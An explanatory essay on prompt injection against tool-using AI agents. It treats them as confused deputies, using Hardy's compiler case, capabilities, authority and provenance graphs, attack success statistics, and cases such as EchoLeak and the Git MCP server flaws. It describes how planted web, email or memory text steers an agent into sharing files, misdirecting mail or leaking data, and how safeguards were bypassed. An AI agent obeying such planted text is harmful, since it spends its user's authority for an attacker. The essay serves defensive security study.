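# Prompt injection and borrowed authority: what a hijacked AI agent can do with its user's credentials

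## Agents, credentials and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model run in a program loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. The tools might search the web, read a mailbox, edit files or pay an invoice. Many of them require a user's account, so the agent works with that person's credentials (a password, a session cookie, an access token), and the service treats the agent's requests as the user's own. This creates a security problem because an outsider who can get text into the model's input can, if the model follows it, make requests in the user's name.

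Computer security had a name for this kind of failure long before such agents existed. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led to use it for someone who isn't entitled to that use. The original case, from the late 1970s, involved a compiler and a billing file. Engineers found a clean fix for it, but that fix only partly applies to agents.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program, called the host program, turns some of that text into action. It first gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. When the model outputs a tool call (a structured request containing a tool name and a value for each argument), the host program selects the stored credential for the relevant service and sends the actual request. It then adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from when it produces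 its next output, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model answers the user instead of making another call.

If Ana asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's web page and email the summary to her manager, the model first outputs a call to a page-fetching tool, and the text of the page enters the context. The model then outputs a call to the mail tool with a recipient, a subject and a body, and the host program sends the email from Ana's account.

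Researchers had worked out the pattern by early 2023. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) cites Toolformer, a model trained to infer which API to call, when, and with which arguments (an API is the interface through which one program makes requests of another). It also cites ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions, using the result of each action in the next step.

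In a sensible design, the host program keeps the password or token out of the model's context and attaches it only after the model has produced its call. This protects the credential from theft but does little against misuse, because the model can still use the credential by naming the tool in a call.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C dates the term to 2022. He attributes the problem to developers combining their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt, then treating the model's output as if a solid boundary had separated the two.

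In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. Perez and colleagues tried early examples on GPT-3 and applications built on it. These attacks either diverted the model from the task its developer had set or extracted the developer's hidden prompt. Such attackers mostly target systems they are using themselves, which limits whom they can hurt.

Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no direct access to the model plants instructions in material that the model is likely to retrieve while working for someone else. They tested this on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open, and found that text invisible to the human visitor still reached the model and steered it. Among the threats they listed was a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, collects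 personal data and emails it out, with no human involved. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate for interview.

### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

How much damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the receiving service checks. "Permission" is too loose a word for this.

Authentication means verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. The usual example is the password. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes its basic form, in which the user types the name of the person he claims to be and then a secret that presumably only that person knows.

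Authorisation means granting a party access to something. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine an airline where a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone booked on his flights. The two agents have different authorisation even though both can prove who they are.

Delegation is a recorded grant that lets one party act on another's behalf. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, a standards group, Alice changes a file's access control list (the record of who may do what with it) so that Bob can read the file but not write to it. If Bob wants Carol to read it too, he has to ask Alice. If Alice is away, he can wait or, more likely, give Carol his login. Carol can then read the file, but the system has no record of her, and she can do everything Bob can.

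An agent logged in as its user is in Carol's position, using a borrowed identity. Its requests authenticate as Ana, so the service looks up Ana's permissions and lets the agent do anything she may do. OAuth, a common protocol for issuing access tokens, can give an agent narrower access than the password would. None of these checks establishes whose idea the request was.

### Hardy's compiler

The classic case comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" with some inessential details changed. It happened at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

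Tymshare kept a compiler called FORT in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff later changed the compiler to record statistics on which language features people used. It wrote them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX, whose name was hard-coded in the compiler. To write there, the compiler needed a right of its own, regardless of who ran it, so the staff gave it "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in the directory that contained it.

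The billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name, ran the compiler, and gave (SYSX)BILL as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

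The user was allowed to run the compiler and to name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The operating system applied its rule correctly. The user had no right to write to BILL, but the system never checked the user's rights, because the compiler's license alone was enough to open the file.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs, and none worked. Forbidding output files in other directories would have blocked people who had good reasons to send output there. The programmers couldn't have written a check for names in SYSX because that name didn't exist when they wrote the code, and such a check might also have blocked users with legitimate access to the directory. A check for BILL alone would have left SYSX's other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added.

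The staff added a system call that let the compiler declare whether it was acting on its own license or on the user's authority. This protected BILL, since a request to open it on the user's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs held authority over things other than files. The rules for opening a file had also been growing, and they took fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

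He attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its license and its user, and no way to specify which one a given write relied on.

### Ambient authority and the capability

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". For example, a Unix program opening a file supplies a name but no credential for that particular file, and the request succeeds or fails according to the program's permissions. Ambient authority therefore lets a program reach any resource that it can name and has rights to, and in Hardy's story a stranger supplied the name.

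Complete mediation, one of eight design principles Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. On Hardy's account, Tymshare's system made that check. But Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principle implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and the compiler case did not meet that condition. The user chose BILL, but the operating system received the request as the compiler's.

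Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The home files license violated this principle because it let the compiler write to a whole directory when it needed to write only one file. If the staff had confined the license to STAT, the billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have wrecked the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file, as Hardy notes in a parenthesis. Tight permissions limit the damage a confused deputy can do, but they don't prevent the confusion.

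For the same reason, it helps to distinguish permission from authority in a wider sense. A party's permissions are what the system's records allow it to do directly. Its authority is everything it can bring about, including through programs that act on its behalf. The Tymshare user had no permission to write to BILL but overwrote it anyway. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) makes a related criticism of earlier research on access control, which had assumed that only the arrangement of access rights controlled access.

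Hardy's answer was the capability, a grant that names a resource and carries the right to use it. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's textbook on capability systems, traces the word to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for a hypothetical operating system. In their design, every running process has a list of capabilities. Each entry identifies one object and the kinds of access allowed to it, such as read only or read and write, and the process refers to the object by the entry's position in the list. It therefore can't refer to an object that isn't on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket", meaning that a program can't make one by guessing a name.

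In a capability version of Hardy's story, the compiler holds a capability for STAT and uses it to write statistics. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The user has no capability for BILL and so can't pass one. Typing (SYSX)BILL achieves nothing, because a name alone can't open a file. A set of University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, gives a present-day version in which a small launcher program with limited authority of its own opens the debugging file and hands the compiler a file descriptor. This is the number by which a running program refers to a file that is already open, so the compiler never has to open the file by name.

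A capability combines the name of a resource with the right to use it, which access lists keep separate. Miller and colleagues argue that when the two are separate, a program can apply one party's right to a resource that a different party picked. With a capability, whoever picks the resource must also supply the right to use it, so Miller and colleagues conclude that this common form of the confused deputy problem "simply cannot occur".

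There is a condition attached, however. Separate capabilities help as long as the program uses each one for its intended purpose, and Miller and colleagues concede that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. (Hardy was a senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system ran on capabilities, so his remarks on how small and fast such systems turned out to be come from an interested party. The logic of the compiler case doesn't depend on them.)

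### Where the agent differs from the compiler

The compiler's confusion was narrow. It treated the user's input only as a file name, so no choice of characters could have made it stop compiling and start deleting things. Its programmers had also decided in advance what each write was for, with separate code for statistics and debugging output, so giving each piece of code the right capability solves the problem.

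An agent has no such pieces. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the page a tool has just fetched reach the model as one run of text, and the model uses that text to produce both the name of the next tool and the values to pass to it. David C writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

He contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can stop that attack with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never treats the input as an instruction. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a similar fix. Developers can train a model to put instructions ahead of instruction-like text in its data, mark which parts of the prompt are data, or screen incoming text for attacks,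 but he thinks these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". This is a judgement about how current models work rather than a proof, and someone may yet build a model that enforces a boundary between instructions and data. For now, it still seems right to assume that a model can be confused in this way when giving an agent access to a mailbox.

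Capabilities remain useful under that assumption, because injected text can't give the agent new rights. But the condition that Miller and colleagues attached fails. Tymshare could rely on a compiler to use its STAT capability for statistics, because a programmer had written it that way. An agent decides at every step what to use each capability for, and an attacker may have written part of the text that determines the decision.

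David C advises putting the main protection outside the model, in deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do, and assuming that a successful injection amounts to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule from an exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive, but taken literally it would stop Ana's ordinary errand halfway. The errand requires the model to read her supplier's page and send mail from her account, and after reading the page the model would lose access to her mailbox because the supplier shouldn't have it.

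## How planted text becomes an authorised action

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to summarise a supplier's web page for her manager, and somebody has planted instructions in that page. That person could be the supplier, an intruder on the supplier's site, or a stranger who left a product review there. The instructions can lead the assistant to send an email or take some other action in Ana's name, even when no password has leaked and every component is working normally.

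### From the page to the mail service

At the start, the host program has good information. Ana has logged in, so it can attribute the request to her. But the request leaves a lot open. It refers to "my manager" without giving an address, so the agent has to look one up, and it doesn't list the things the agent should leave alone. (Nobody asks a colleague to send an email and adds that he shouldn't give away the company's files while he's at it.)

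The model outputs a call to the page-fetching tool, and the host program downloads the page. The host program can record which site the text came from, but it has no record of who wrote each part and can't reliably separate sentences about the supplier's products from sentences aimed at an AI agent. Ana may not be able to spot the planted sentences either, since Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that text invisible to a human visitor still reaches the model.

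The page's text then enters the context along with Ana's request. A careful developer puts markers around that text and instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. This helps, but the markers are also text in the same context, and the model's next output depends on all of it.

The model's output is a tool call, for example to the mail tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The host program can read these values and still has Ana's request and the page, but it has no record of which text led the model to output the call. Asking the model wouldn't settle this, because its answer would come from the same context, which includes the planted instructions.

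In an ordinary setup, the host program now confirms that the tool exists and the values have the right format, then attaches Ana's access token and sends the request. Format checks catch little here. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email whose body contains customer data from a different task. The call to send it passes every data-type check but violates the purpose of the task.

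The mail service has the least information to work with. It receives a token and a request to send a message, checks that the token is valid and covers sending mail, and sends the message. It never receives Ana's original request or the supplier's page, so it gets a valid token and an address whether Ana or the page chose the recipient. Like the operating system in Hardy's compiler case, it applies its rule correctly to a request whose real origin it can't determine.

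Afterwards, the mail log lists Ana as the sender. The service's confirmation goes back into the context, and the model generates a message telling Ana that it has sent the summary. This may be true if the agent completed her task as well as the attacker's. Reconstructing what happened can be hard. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

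### Variants A, B and C

The planted text can change different parts of what the agent does, and it matters a great deal which part.

In variant A, the agent uses a tool that the task doesn't need. For example, the page might contain an instruction to share a folder from Ana's company drive with an outside address. Her task has nothing to do with the drive, so anyone who compared the tool call with her request would notice the mismatch. The drive service can't make that comparison because it receives only a valid token for Ana's account and an ordinary sharing request.

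In variant B, the agent sends the email to a different recipient. Ana's errand needs the mail tool, so using it looks fine. Only the address is wrong, and noticing that requires knowing who her manager is. A summary of a public web page has little value to an attacker, but the same change of address would also work if Ana wanted a summary of a confidential contract.

In variant C, the agent sends the email to Ana's manager, but with contents that Ana didn't want sent. The planted text might direct the agent to report that the supplier's bank details have changed, or to include a passage from Ana's private notes. Both the tool and the recipient match her request, and the manager has good reason to believe the email because it came from Ana's account.

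| Case | Tool | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's errand | Mail | Her manager | A fair summary of the page |
| Variant A | File sharing | An outside address | A folder from her drive |
| Variant B | Mail | An address Ana didn't choose | The summary |
| Variant C | Mail | Her manager | Something Ana didn't want sent |

### Authority and content as two graphs

Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection against agents with tools as a way around authorisation. When an injected instruction leads an agent to read a file or transfer money, the harm is that someone without authority has got the agent to use another person's authority. They consider the usual description of prompt injection, as hostile text that makes a model ignore its instructions, incomplete for such agents. They explain their view with two graphs, each a set of points joined by arrows.

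The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. It runs from the human user to the operator (the organisation that configures the agent and provides its credentials), the main agent, any helper agents, and finally the tool endpoints (the services, files and websites that the calls reach). In a well-built system, authority can only stay the same or shrink along the way. For Ana's errand, the path runs from Ana through her company and the assistant to the mail service. The supplier holds no authority in this graph because Ana never granted it any.

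The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. The supplier does appear in this graph, with one arrow from its page into the model's context and another from the context into the body of the email. Both arrows are legitimate because Ana asked for a summary of that page.

Tool endpoints appear in both graphs. An agent needs permission to read an inbox, for instance, and the inbox also contains text written by strangers. On this account, the attack succeeds when the agent treats data from an endpoint as a command from the user. Every link in the delegation graph still looks valid, but the agent is now using Ana's authority to follow the attacker's instructions.

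The severity of an attack therefore depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the text is. A crude sentence does more damage through an agent that can pay invoices than an ingenious one does through an agent that can only check the weather. Surapani and colleagues conclude that whenever the agent proposes a call, software should check the delegation graph to determine what authority the agent has, and the provenance graph to determine whether the content behind the call was allowed to invoke that authority.

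Some versions of the attack take a longer path. An agent with a memory may store planted text today and retrieve it next month, when it looks like part of the agent's own notes. Surapani and colleagues cite work by Patlan and colleagues, who found that agents can be more vulnerable to instructions planted in memory than to direct injection, because the model treats an old entry as established context. Where several agents work together, one hijacked agent can pass the instructions to the others, and each makes its requests with valid credentials.

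The two graphs explain well why valid credentials prove so little, but the second is difficult to draw. Companies already keep much of the delegation graph in their permission records, but nobody has a comparable record of what goes on inside a model. Each output depends on the whole context, so a cautious analyst would draw an arrow from the supplier's page to every later call, including the email that Ana wanted. Variant C is harder still, because the body of the email is supposed to come from the page. The graphs show where the failure occurs, but deciding which influences are acceptable requires further rules, and Surapani and colleagues themselves list tracking these influences among the open problems.

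### How often the attacks succeed

Published hijack rates range from zero to over 90%. They depend heavily on the model, but also on how many attempts the attacker gets, what safeguards are running, and what sort of work the agent is doing.

The broadest independent comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests covering 78 model releases by late 2026. Gray Swan runs public contests in breaking AI models and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, gives the prompt-injection results. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. They succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an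 open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a 64.7% success rate against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A company that swaps one of these models for another, perhaps to save money, could therefore raise the attack success rate from about one in forty to nineteen in twenty without changing anything else about its agent.

Gray Swan's November 2026 contest counted single attempts instead, and break rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for the same Nemotron model. These contests collect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own safety rules) as well as injections, so the figures don't measure Ana's risk from injections alone.

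An earlier set of Gray Swan results appeared in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on tests of the new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces them. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Their success rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

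Opus 5's 2.0% can't be reliably ranked against Gemini's 2.3% because the two figures may well come from different sets of attacks. Gray Swan's changelog for December 2026 mentions a version 2.0 of its injection benchmark.

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports newer figures published by OpenAI. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect figure is the one that matters for Ana, and it leaves a failure rate of nearly 3%.

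The type of work an agent does can matter more than the model it runs on. Earlier in 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. When the model worked as a browser agent without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. VentureBeat also reports that 200 attempts against the older Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the agent worked through a graphical interface. Ana's assistant reads web pages written by outsiders, so the browser figures are the better guide to her risk.

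### The case for training and classifiers

Developers lower these rates mainly by training the model to resist planted instructions or by adding classifiers, which are separate models that check for attacks in what the agent reads or for danger in the actions the agent is about to take.

Training seems to have worked rather well. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, the attack success rate per attempt fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. For Opus 5, which followed in July, thespacelab.tv reports 3.70%. The tests may have changed between system cards, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

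Classifiers and other safeguards further reduced the success rate of browser attacks, from 31.5% to 0.5% for Opus 4.8. With Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. thespacelab.tv describes the safeguards as probes that examine what the model reads and a classifier that reviews risky actions before they run. The classifier can therefore catch an attack that has already fooled the main model. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but the results still indicate a real obstacle for attackers.

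There is also a good argument for defences that work on meaning, because a simple rule can check a recipient against a list but can't check whether a summary is honest. A model might at least detect that a sentence about new bank details doesn't belong in Ana's email.

Still, training against prompt injection has to cover the right attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of this by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology on a small model, Qwen3-4B. They collected 7,132 successful attacks with one automated tool, PISmith, and 4,282 with another, RL-Hammer, then retrained the model on each collection separately. On attacks new to both retrained models, the one trained on PISmith's larger collection did worse. At its worst, it failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared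 with 11 of 40 for the other.

The team's explanation is that an automated tool tends to find one trick that works and then reword it thousands of times. The test covered only forty tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried. Developers who claim to have trained on thousands of attacks should therefore also report how many different techniques those attacks used.

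The same researchers built a training system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. With no attack present, the retrained Qwen3-4B finished 64.95% of its tasks, slightly up from 61.86% before training.

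A cruder filter can keep the agent from completing the user's task. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any email or document that it flags. Under one attack it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent using it completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time. With a filter like that, Ana's supplier could stop her from getting a summary by planting text that the filter flags.

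OpenAI has automated the search for attacks on a larger scale. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained through self-play (a method in which models improve by competing against each other) to find weaknesses before a wider release. OpenAI says it did this partly because its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. That is good news about the models, but a near-perfect score on one of those tests is no longer very informative.

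### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker seldom has to stop after one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent (so that the outcome of one tells you nothing about the outcome of another), then the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Opus 5's rate of 0.2% per attempt, the formula gives an attacker about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, 18% in 100, and 86% in 1,000. The chance reaches 50% after about 350 attempts.

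Independence is a strong assumption, but several tests provide enough data to check it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Opus 4.5's rates on a Gray Swan benchmark for one, ten and 100 attempts. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 and the Opus 5 system card can be used for the same check. The last column below shows the formula's result for each single-attempt rate.

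| Model and source | Rate on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured rate | Rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

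The measured rate is lower than the formula's in every row, and the gap is widest where the attacker gets 100 tries or more. The formula overstates the danger in tests of this kind, probably because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and keep failing in others however often the attacker tries. Repetition still clearly helps the attacker. Opus 4.5's rate rose from about one in twenty to nearly two in three, and Opus 4.6's rate after 200 attempts was 57.1% even with safeguards, compared with 78.6% without them.

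Attempts can also be counted across users. If 10,000 people's agents read the same planted page and each has a 0.2% chance of being hijacked, the expected number of hijacked agents is 10,000 × 0.002, or 20, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if the agents all run the same model on the same text, nearly all of them may resist or nearly all may fail together. The 0.2% is also an average over many attacks, and a real attacker can pick the one that works best.

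Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable when the worst result is a poor answer, but not when the action is irreversible and the attacker can try again. They also object to counting every successful attack equally, which treats a leaked subject line the same as an emptied account. A useful test would measure how much authority the attacker could gain.

### Attackers who adapt

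In the calculation so far, the attacker repeats the same attack. A serious attacker looks at what failed, changes the text and tries again. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, and a defence that does well against a fixed list of attacks may do badly against it.

Nasr and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attackers have an advantage because they can study a defence after its designers have committed to it. The paper predates the models and safeguards of 2026, so its results don't show how those would fare. But they are a good reason to ask whether the people who measured any low attack success rate were free to adapt their attacks to the defence.

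In PIPETTE, ordinary attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who kept rewriting their text, for around 250 tries, succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so adaptation can't explain the entire gap.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a setting called Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this setting. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried a targeted attack and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time. His sample was small and he was measuring one attack of his own design, so his figure isn't an estimate of the overall risk,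 but his success shows that the firm's 0.00% wasn't one either.

Opus 5's browser agent had no failures in 129 scenarios, a result that should be read with similar care. It is striking, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats it as a big deal. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent meets, an agent with a true failure rate of about 2.3% would pass such a test without a failure one time in twenty. The assumption of random sampling also favours the agent, because an attacker chooses the scenario.

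Public contests come closer to real conditions, because many people attack the same models for prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a contest on indirect injection that Gray Swan designed with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. Contestants had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. Dziemian's summary of the results, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that attacks succeeded against every model. The average was nearly 600 attacks per person, a level of persistence that a criminal expecting to profit could match.

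### Whether the weakness can ever be removed

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted the same month that it may never be fully solved.

A model that resists nearly every attack in a test may still lack a boundary between instructions and data, so the falling attack success rates of 2026 don't really contradict David C.

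He advises organisations to treat injection as a residual risk they have to manage, and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He is especially doubtful about filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. He sees some hope in monitoring, because an attacker will probably need to refine the attack, and a run of failed tool calls in the logs may give early warning. Monitoring won't help if attackers refine the attack using their own account.

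David C also fears a repeat of SQL injection. By the time those attacks peaked, around 2010, SQL databases had become a core part of many websites, but few of those sites had dealt with the risk, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults arrived. He suggests that a language model may not be a good fit for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. Ana's company could perhaps tolerate an occasional misdirected summary of a public web page, but it would find it harder to tolerate the same risk in an assistant that can also open her files and pay the supplier.

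## What the borrowed identity puts within reach

A hijacked agent can take only actions that its tools let it request and that the services behind them accept. Comparing all these actions with the ones its task requires helps measure how much is at risk.

### Reach and excess

Let *E* be the set of calls that the agent's tools expose. A call here means an operation together with its arguments, so sending an email to Ana's manager and sending one to a stranger are two different calls. Let *A* be the set of calls that services accept under the agent's credentials. The agent's reach, *R*, is the overlap between them:

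R = E ∩ A

The mail service may allow Ana to delete her whole mailbox, but an agent with no delete tool can't request the deletion. A payment tool is useless if Ana's account isn't authorized to make payments.

Let *N* be the set of calls that the task needs. The excess, *R* − *N*, is everything the agent could do for an attacker but has no reason to do for Ana. If part of *N* lies outside *R*, the agent can't finish its job and somebody soon complains that the permissions are too tight, but nobody gets a similar warning when they are too loose.

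The table shows this count for Ana's errand, using invented numbers. Suppose her assistant can open the pages of 50 suppliers and write to 400 contacts, some of them outside the company. Her mailbox holds 12,000 messages and her drive holds 3,000 files. The count leaves out free text, such as the body of an email, because it can vary without limit.

| Operation | Calls in *R* | Calls in *N* |
|---|---|---|
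| Open a supplier's page | 50 | 1 |
| Look up a contact's address | 400 | 1 |
| Read a message | 12,000 | 0 |
| Read a file | 3,000 | 0 |
| Share a file with a contact | 3,000 × 400 = 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Send an email to a contact | 400 | 1 |
| Total | 1,215,850 | 3 |

The excess is 1,215,847 calls. Nearly all of it comes from file sharing, which takes two arguments, so the choices multiply. Without that tool, *R* falls to 15,850 calls. If the assistant also loses the tools for reading messages and files, 850 remain.

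These totals don't measure harm. Most of the 12,000 messages may be newsletters, and one fraudulent payment could do more harm than losing all of them. The exercise is useful for identifying which calls are in the excess.

Variant A, in which the agent shares Ana's files, falls in the excess because her errand needs no sharing. Variant B does too, because it is one of the 399 emails, out of 400 possible, that go to somebody other than her manager. Variant C does not, because the count ignores an email's body and so places every email to her manager in *N*. Counting bodies as well would put dishonest summaries in the excess, but somebody would have to specify the honest ones in advance, and Ana wouldn't need a summary if she could do that.

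### Sources and outlets

An attacker who wants to steal information usually needs two calls, one to read it and one to send it out. Suppose Ana's assistant can read from five sources (the web, her mailbox, her drive, her calendar and her notes) and send through three outlets (email, file sharing and calendar invitations). An administrator would approve these as eight grants, each of which may look reasonable. But the model can copy text from any source to any outlet, so the eight grants create 5 × 3 = 15 paths. Ana's errand needs only the path from the web to email.

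In general, *s* sources and *o* outlets require *s* + *o* grants and create *s* × *o* paths. Giving this assistant a sixth source would add three paths, and giving it a fourth outlet would add five. Its page-fetching tool may already be a fourth outlet, because a request for a web page includes an address, which can carry data to whoever runs the site. Counting that tool as an outlet brings the total to 20 paths.

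Simon Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. He had seen this combination leak data in a dozen products. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak. Without private data or a way to send it out, there is no path for a leak, and without malicious text, nobody is steering the agent along one.

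Tools can combine in worse ways than this. Many agents get their tools from programs called MCP servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic created. The security firm Cyata found three flaws in Anthropic's own server for Git, the system programmers use to track versions of their code. Combined with a second server that handles files, the flaws let an attacker run programs on the host machine. TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata as saying that each server "might look safe in isolation" and reports no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

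One of the three flaws bypassed the administrator's list of allowed repositories (project folders), so the real *R* was larger than the settings showed. Anthropic fixed all three in December 2025 and removed one tool. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* recommends judging an agent's permissions as a whole instead of tool by tool.

### Why the agent doesn't inherit everything

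People often warn that an agent logged in as its user inherits everything the user can do. This is a useful scare but usually an overstatement. The agent can't use functions that none of its tools expose. A service may also refuse a request that arrives with valid credentials, perhaps because the access token covers only reading, or because the service wants the password again before it changes a bank account. Such a prompt stops the agent if only Ana can answer it. (If the codes arrive in a mailbox the agent can read, the prompt may not stop much.)

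The slogan is closest to true for agents with very general tools. A command shell, which runs whatever commands the agent types, is only one tool, but it exposes most of what the machine can do. A browser logged in to all of Ana's accounts is similar. With tools like these, *E* is so large that nearly all the limits have to come from the services' own checks.

The slogan can also understate what an attacker can do. Some agents run on an organisation's credentials, which allow actions that no ordinary user may take. A call within *R* can sometimes get the attacker new credentials, which enlarges *R* for the next call.

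Four published cases show how much more access real agents had than their tasks required. Researchers demonstrated the flaw in each, but only the Cline case is also linked to a known intrusion.

### Agents with a user's access

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on its user's work mail and documents. The security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could extract data from a user's Copilot by sending the user one email, without the user clicking on anything. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained several bypasses, including one that evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected text and another that got around link redaction.

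Copilot was using the recipient's authority. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that an attacker could take anything in Copilot's context, which could include sensitive company data. To answer an ordinary question, Copilot needs to read some of that data and show an answer on the user's screen, but it doesn't need to be able to send data to a stranger's server.

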